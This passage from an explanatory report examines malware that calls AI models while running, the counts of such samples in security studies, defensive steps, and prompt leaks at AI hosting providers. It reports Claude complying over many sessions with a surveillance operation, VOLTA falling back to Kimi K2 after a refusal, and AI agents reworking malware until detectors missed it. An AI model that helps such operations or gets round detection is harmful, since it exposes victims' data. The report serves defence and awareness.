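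The evidence that someone operates NIK C2 is stronger than the equivalent evidence for VOLTA. Talos found at least three versions of NIK C2 and an active server whose security certificate carried a name that also appears in the malware. It concluded with moderate confidence that NIK C2 is a working product rather than a proof of concept. The server does not show how many computers NIK C2 has infected.

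### Does a model replace the work that takes the most attention?

According to Fetterman, quoted by Help Net Security, the attackers behind both VOLTA and CLOSEDQUORUM "identify the step that requires the most sustained human attention" and replace it with a request to a model. The CLOSEDQUORUM post calls the result "effort displacement". The program takes over a whole stage of the attack and can continue while the criminal sleeps, rather than just helping the criminal work faster.

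| Malware | Step given to a model | Who usually does it without a model | Does the claim fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOLTA | Assessing one victim's data | A person, if anyone | Mostly |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Choosing the next action | A person or a fixed sequence | Partly |
| QUIETVAULT | Searching for secrets | Ordinary software | Poorly |
| NIK C2 | Answering the criminal's questions | A person | Poorly |

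VOLTA is the best example of malware using AI to do work that is slow for a person, in this case judging what a victim owns. Criminals never read most stealer logs, so for many victims VOLTA would add an assessment that no person would have written, rather than replace human work.

Whether CLOSEDQUORUM fits depends on what it is compared with. A criminal who controls a computer remotely may spend hours deciding what to do next, and CLOSEDQUORUM is designed to make that unnecessary. But an ordinary infostealer follows a fixed sequence, so it already needs nobody to make such decisions. Because the models have so few options to choose from, they take over only a small part of what a skilled intruder does.

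QUIETVAULT uses a model to search for files, a step that infostealers have long automated by matching names or keywords. The model may recognize a secret that a keyword search would miss, which would make the search more thorough but save the attacker little effort.

With NIK C2, the criminal has to be present to ask each question. Talos argues that the malware removes the delay between stealing data and using it, which used to give defenders time to notice. Fetterman distinguishes this gain in speed from effort displacement, and made the claim about effort displacement only for VOLTA and CLOSEDQUORUM, so NIK C2 is not a counterexample. But the claim would be a poor general guide to where criminals will use AI next. QUIETVAULT's author seems to have used AI tools because they were available, not because searching had been hard work for a person.

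### What Unit 42 counted

The Unit 42 study gives a better idea of how common such malware is than the four or five well-described programs, which are too few to show this. Unit 42 collected 405 samples from public reports, its company's file-analysis service and VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for dozens of antivirus programs to scan. It then searched records from customers' computers for December 2024 to June 2025 and found only 12 of the samples.

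Unit 42 found the other 97% or so only in collections of suspicious files and in systems for testing them. A separate check of files that customers' firewalls and computers forwarded for analysis from June 2024 to June 2025 found 15 to 20 of the samples.

The collection ranged from ransomware that calls a model to cryptocurrency-mining malware whose only connection to AI was "ChatGPT" in its filename. Many samples were demonstrations with settings that would make no sense in a crime. Some demanded that ransom be paid to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw money, and others could attack only the computer they were running on or a private network.

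Unit 42 also treats detailed debug logging as a sign that malware is a demonstration, reasoning that no working criminal would leave it on. By that standard, VOLTA's debug log would suggest a test, though a careless criminal could also have left logging on.

The 12 samples that did reach customers are even less like VOLTA than the total suggests:

- Most were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several research groups believe its author wrote partly with AI. Unit 42's text mentions seven versions, while its list of samples has eight.
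- One was a fake recipe app called Recipe Lister.
- The remaining three were a backdoor disguised as a Dropbox installer, a copy of the infostealer Rhadamanthys, and a file posing as part of a Chinese antivirus program.

Unit 42 links the 12 programs to AI by how they were written or delivered, and does not describe any of them as calling a model while running. If none of them does, Unit 42 found no programs like VOLTA on customers' computers.

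The count of 12 samples also doesn't show how many computers each one reached or infected, because a program that appeared on one computer counts the same as one that appeared on many. Recipe Lister alone appeared at more than 50 organizations and set off over 9,600 alerts, although Unit 42 says its company's software blocked it every time.

### Why Arctic Wolf found 22,000 files

Arctic Wolf, another security company, searched several malware collections for files from February 2025 to February 2026 that matched its rules for traces of AI. It found 22,331, which is 55 times the count above. Arctic Wolf concludes that attackers now routinely use AI to help develop malware.

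Most of the rules look for signs that a model wrote the code, such as long explanatory comments, numbered steps, emoji and leftover references from a web search. The two companies' numbers are compatible because Arctic Wolf counted files in collections, while Unit 42 saw its 12 files on customers' computers.

| What the company counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42: samples with some link to AI | Not stated | 405 |
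| Unit 42: samples seen on customers' computers | December 2024–June 2025 | 12 |
| Arctic Wolf: files with traces of AI | February 2025–February 2026 | 22,331 |
| Arctic Wolf: files with signs of calling a model while running | Same | about 1,800 (8%) |
| Arctic Wolf: files linked to known attackers or attacks | Same | about 310 (1.4%) |

If a beginner asked a model for 500 versions of a password stealer and uploaded them all to see which ones antivirus programs catch, Arctic Wolf's total could rise by 500, even if none of them infected anyone. A single program that infected 100,000 computers would add one. Some of the files Arctic Wolf counted couldn't have infected anyone, because they failed at the first step, when they tried to load a component that doesn't exist in the form the model-written code required.

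It is also unclear how many of the files are malware. When Arctic Wolf collected them, 39% went unrecognized by any antivirus program. The company suggests these files were new or made to avoid detection, which is plausible, but some may also be harmless. Harmless code written with AI has the same comments and emoji, and people upload harmless files to malware collections too. Arctic Wolf examined 92 samples in depth, so it could not have checked every match by hand.

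The search may also have missed some AI-written malware. Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, looks for similar signs in malicious scripts but notes that compiling code into a finished program removes its comments. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Kaye said she had not knowingly taken apart malware written entirely by AI in her current job. Her work focuses on advertising fraud, so her experience is weak evidence about infostealers.

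The roughly 1,800 files with signs of calling a model are the closest match to VOLTA, but Arctic Wolf describes much of their use of AI, such as making up names or writing messages, as "relatively primitive". Malware can also contact an AI service without using a model. Microsoft (2025) analyzed malware called SesameOp that used an OpenAI service only to collect the attacker's commands and send back the results.

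Talos uses another definition for its CAIRN project, in which "AI-integrated" malware includes programs that attack AI systems or steal access to them (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). An infostealer that takes Claude sessions could therefore count even if it never sends Claude a request. Al Bayan reports that Talos found about 20 more AI-linked samples while developing and testing CAIRN, but this is not an estimate of how many exist.

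### Is the threat overstated?

The security company Recorded Future has argued that many announcements of the "first AI malware" describe narrow demonstrations. CLOSEDQUORUM partly supports this, because Talos used the word "first" in the title of its post about the program but never saw it work from start to finish. Talos acknowledges in the notes for the *Beers with Talos* podcast episode "Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing" that proving such malware works takes more investigation than finding AI in it.

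Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells security products, which gives it a reason to emphasize new threats and also a reason to say that existing products work well enough. Its evidence that they do is fairly good, at least for the 12 samples, because the company's products detected them by the same means as other malware. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware and not how it runs. This fits the 12 samples well but is wrong about VOLTA and NIK C2, which contact a model while running.

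The main weakness of the sceptical case is the age of its data. Unit 42 published its study in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers end in June 2025, so they cannot include any of the 405 samples made after that. In July 2025, a month after the records end, Ukraine's national cyber emergency team reported LAMEHUG, which Help Net Security calls the earliest known AI-integrated malware. LAMEHUG arrived in a phishing campaign and used Qwen to get commands.

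The study is good evidence that malware calling a model was very rare on protected company computers in early 2025, but it provides almost no evidence about late 2026. QUIETVAULT, the live NIK C2 server and VOLTA were all discovered after the study's records end, which suggests that the number of victims has risen from close to zero. The size of the increase is unknown, because researchers could have made much the same handful of discoveries whether such malware had reached 100 victims or 100,000.

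Anthropic has more recent data on criminals' use of AI, though not on malware that calls a model. It studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), 560 of them (67%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 had used it to move deeper into a network they had broken into. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

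Anthropic studied only the accounts with enough detail and designed the risk scores itself, so the rise may partly reflect which cases it chose. Still, its figures, like Arctic Wolf's, show that criminals use AI much more often to build their tools than to run them.

Arctic Wolf found that even when building tools, experienced criminals add AI to their existing methods to save time and produce new variants quickly. The resulting malware still has to do things that can expose it, such as starting unexpected programs or contacting the attacker. When Arctic Wolf tested some of its samples in a lab, its own software blocked most of them before they could run.

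This evidence can't show whether malware like VOLTA is spreading, because most of it is about malware that people write with AI, which may never contact a model. But VOLTA fits the same pattern, since it steals what infostealers have stolen for years and would mainly save its operator time.

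## What victims, defenders and AI companies can do

VOLTA steals much the same data as other infostealers, so most of the usual advice to victims applies. It also relies on outside companies for AI assessment and delivery, and each of them could interrupt part of what it does.

### What victims should do, and in what order

Clubic points out that Talos has not said how VOLTA reaches a computer, so users have no particular trap to watch for. That leaves the ordinary precautions of checking where a program comes from before installing it, keeping antivirus software running, and keeping Windows and other programs up to date.

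After an infection, the most useful thing on the computer may be volta_debug.txt, the log that VOLTA leaves in the AppData folder, where Windows programs keep their settings. Talos advises preserving it, according to ITPro, because its timestamped entries show exactly what VOLTA collected. If Owen, the invented victim from earlier sections, found this file on his laptop, he should copy it to a USB stick before doing anything else, since reinstalling Windows could erase it. The log might show that VOLTA found his employer's cloud keys, which his employer would want to know that day, but it can't show what the thief has done with them.

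He should then work through these steps:

1. Remove the malware, or reinstall Windows.
2. Sign out of every account on all devices.
3. Change the passwords, starting with email.
4. Replace API keys, SSH keys and other login files.
5. Move any cryptocurrency to a new wallet.

Removing the malware comes before replacing stolen credentials because it could otherwise steal the new ones. Anthropic describes criminals who gave victims a credential stealer disguised as AI software. When a reset made a stolen account unusable, the program found the new session on the same computer and sent that too. VOLTA runs once and deletes itself, so it shouldn't do this, but whatever installed VOLTA may have installed something else.

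Cleaning a laptop can take hours, though, and the stolen sessions may keep working the whole time. If Owen has a phone or another computer that he trusts, he should disconnect the laptop and start securing his accounts from that device immediately.

Owen needs to end the sessions as well as change the passwords because some services leave existing logins open after a password change. Email comes first because other services send their password reset links there, and a thief who can still read his inbox could use them to undo much of his work.

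The new passwords should also be random, because VOLTA prompts the model to look for links between passwords and personal details. If Owen's old password was his street address, he shouldn't replace it with his parents' address.

A wallet's recovery phrase can't be changed, so anyone who copied it can use it as long as the wallet holds money. If the phrase was in a readable file, Tom's Hardware recommends moving the funds, preferably to a wallet whose phrase was created on a device with no network connection. This step is last on the list only because a new phrase created on an infected laptop might be stolen too. If Owen has a clean device, he should do it first, because nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer.

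Tom's Hardware advises replacing every key and token and changing passwords "regardless of exposure". This is sensible whatever the log shows, because the log is the only record of the theft and comes from the malware itself.

### Restricting how programs start Chrome

Talos's most specific advice for organizations concerns App-Bound Encryption, a Chrome feature meant to stop other programs from reading cookies and other stored data. VOLTA gets around it by starting Chrome in headless mode, without a visible window. According to ITPro, organizations can block this by restricting which programs may start Chrome that way. Talos also recommends an alert whenever an unfamiliar program tries to do so. Software developers would need an exception because they use headless Chrome to test websites, but few accounts staff would.

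The restriction protects sessions stored in Chrome, which account for much of what VOLTA takes. It may also limit enrichment. If Owen reads Gmail only in Chrome and VOLTA can't copy that session, it can't search his receipts to confirm his address.

But Tom's Hardware notes that the restriction doesn't stop VOLTA's other thefts, its AI request or the delivery. VOLTA could still take Firefox passwords, wallet files, Wi-Fi passwords and server keys.

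The rule also works only on computers the employer manages, and few people have software at home that controls which programs may start others. It doesn't cover an employee's gaming PC, for example, but the employer can stop the employee from checking work email there by refusing logins from computers it doesn't manage.

In IT-Online, Thorsten Rosendahl of Talos recommends judging programs by their behavior, as this rule does, instead of relying only on signatures, the recognizable traits of known malicious files. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then modify and rebuild it until the products no longer did. Signatures are much less useful against an attacker who can do that quickly. Starting Chrome without a window is harder to disguise because it is something the program does, not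 a trait of its file.

Rosendahl also wants defenders to identify the "automated selection logic" behind an attack. That is harder because VOLTA's selection happens inside a model on another company's servers, though a defender can see the connection to that company.

### Watching for connections to AI services

VOLTA sends its AI request from the victim's computer, so the request passes through the victim's network. In an office, the security team can usually see which outside services each computer contacts. Most office computers don't need to connect to OpenRouter, so a connection to it could stand out in a way that one to Gmail or DoorDash would not.

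An alert for connections to services like OpenRouter is more useful when fewer people in the office already use them. In a company with 1,000 computers, one of them infected with VOLTA, three others might contact OpenRouter on the same day. The security team can check all four in a morning. If 300 others contact it, the team has 301 computers to check and will probably ignore the alert.

The team can narrow the list by checking which program made the connection. A connection from a code editor the company has approved is expected, but an unknown program that started Chrome without a window a minute earlier is suspicious. This check requires security software on each computer, because network traffic records alone may not identify the program.

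Even a perfect alert for connections to OpenRouter would come late, because VOLTA makes them only after it has collected the data and used some of the stolen sessions. A copy without an OpenRouter key never connects. Blocking OpenRouter would prevent the assessment of the data but not the theft. Blocking Telegram would do more in a company that doesn't use it, because VOLTA has no other published way of sending out the stolen data.

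### What the companies VOLTA relies on can cut off

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | The request and the account that pays for it | Every AI assessment billed to that account | The theft and the delivery |
| Anthropic or Google | Requests that reach its own models | Assessments by those models | A switch to another company's model |
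| Moonshot AI | Requests that reach its own servers | Kimi K2 on those servers | Kimi K2 on anyone else's servers |
| Telegram | The channel and the files sent to it | Delivery to that channel | The theft, or the opening of a new channel |

Telegram could do the thief the most damage by closing the channel that receives the stolen data. If the OpenRouter key were canceled, the thief would still get the data, but without the AI models' assessment of its value.

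An investigator with a copy of VOLTA can recover its key and channel details. But if Talos is right that VOLTA is for sale, each customer's copies contain a different key and channel, so investigators would need at least one copy from every customer. OpenRouter might find the other accounts faster by searching prompts for the instructions that the copies share, if it keeps prompts or can inspect them as they pass through.

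The account may also belong to someone innocent, since criminals use stolen AI keys to hide their identity. The political hacker in Anthropic's September 2026 report ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys. If the key in a copy of VOLTA turned out to be stolen, canceling it would still be right, but the name on the account would be another victim's.

Anthropic's report predates the VOLTA sample but gives a fair picture of how the company responds to misuse. Anthropic bans the accounts it can connect to an operation, uses what it learns to improve its automated detection, and shares information with authorities and other companies when it considers that appropriate. In one case it banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked Iranian surveillance units. Outsiders sometimes help it find misuse. A tip from people investigating the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, led it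 to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

AI companies detect misuse inconsistently. Anthropic acknowledges that in one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard stopping it. VOLTA should be easier to detect because its copies presumably all send the same instructions.

A ban is harder to apply when a request comes through OpenRouter, because the account belongs to OpenRouter and banning it would cut off many honest developers. Anthropic could instead block requests that match VOLTA's instructions, or ask OpenRouter to find the customer sending them. If Anthropic only blocked the requests, VOLTA would try Kimi K2 next, as it does after a refusal.

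Tom's Hardware and ITPro describe the AI step in detail but quote no response from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI, OpenRouter or Telegram, and no statement about VOLTA from any of them has appeared in other coverage. The companies may still have acted, since they can cancel a key or close a channel without announcing it.

### Why Moonshot AI can't withdraw Kimi K2

Moonshot AI has published Kimi K2's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run the model, so other companies can run it on their own servers and sell access. Moonshot can close accounts on its own service and train later versions to refuse more, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Anthropic and Google keep the weights of Claude and Gemini private, so they have much more control over who uses the models.

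Anthropic's report describes a case from Mali in which a consultant used Claude to help build a phone surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the work, but the ban did not affect the finished platform because it ran on locally installed models.

As Talos describes it, VOLTA is less independent than that platform. It reaches Kimi K2 through OpenRouter, which can refuse a customer whichever company runs the model, so Kimi K2's open weights limit what OpenRouter can do about VOLTA much less than what Moonshot can do. VOLTA's operators could avoid OpenRouter by hosting Kimi K2 privately, but a model with about a trillion parameters needs expensive hardware, and investigators could find the server.

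### When AI hosts leak what they receive

Companies that run models for others also put VOLTA's victims at risk. On 19 November 2026, Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, published an experiment on what happens to prompts after customers send them. HD Moore, its chief research officer, and colleagues sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI services between July and November, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The secrets included web links and keys to Amazon cloud accounts that Dragos controlled.

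UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that researchers sent each secret to one provider in a single request. If someone later used the secret, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked and which provider had received it.

At least three hosting providers showed signs of break-ins. Attackers took a couple of hundred of the Amazon keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too. Some resellers could also read and keep prompts with ordinary logging tools, without breaking into anything.

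Privacy settings didn't reliably help. Many services offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts or replies. UA.News reports that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened planted links from more than half of the requests sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked with this setting or a similar one. Software can open links automatically, so opened links are weaker evidence than the use of a stolen key that a person read the prompts. Another planted link appeared in a Chinese company's internal chat, which is harder to attribute to automatic software.

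In response to the experiment, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models, until they pass new checks. It said that nobody had breached its own systems and that it would adopt Dragos's method of testing, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out that the experiment does not show that every AI provider leaks.

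ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* name the three providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine writes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had identified them. The names are probably right, since the first two articles cite both OpenRouter's announcement and a report by the news site BleepingComputer.

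The three companies disclosed quite different failures, as ENTER.CO describes them:

- At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a login on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored prompts from June and July. Some were requests to Kimi K2.6, a later relative of the model in VOLTA.
- At Phala, an attacker broke into a server that was handling requests from OpenRouter to a DeepSeek model.
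- Novita set up its routing incorrectly and sent some requests to the Chinese company MiniMax, which had made the model in question, between May and November.

These findings suggest that VOLTA could expose a victim twice, first to the thief and then to anyone reading prompts at an AI host. This is an inference, and nobody has reported finding a VOLTA victim's data in such a leak. The evidence bundle would be unusually damaging if leaked, because it puts a person's home address, employer and estimated year of birth in one short text. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that a request may pass through several routers, each of which can read it in full.

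The risk probably depends on which model answers. Anthropic controls which companies may offer Claude, while anyone with the hardware can offer Kimi K2. If Claude refuses, VOLTA sends the same file to Kimi K2, which has a wider and less predictable range of hosts. A refusal could therefore prevent an assessment of Owen's data but still expose his address to more strangers.

Owen has no say in any of this. Dragos advises customers to choose providers carefully and test their privacy settings, but the customer here is the thief. Filters that remove secrets from prompts wouldn't help much either, because they look for text formatted like a key or password, and a home address isn't. OpenRouter also disclaims responsibility in its privacy policy for how models handle what its customers send. Owen can at least check volta_debug.txt, which records whether the request to a model succeeded, to learn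 whether an AI company may have a copy of his file.

If it does, he might want the company to delete it, but an investigator might want the company to keep it as evidence. AI companies already store prompts, partly to detect abuse, and an outsider downloaded stored prompts from Together AI.
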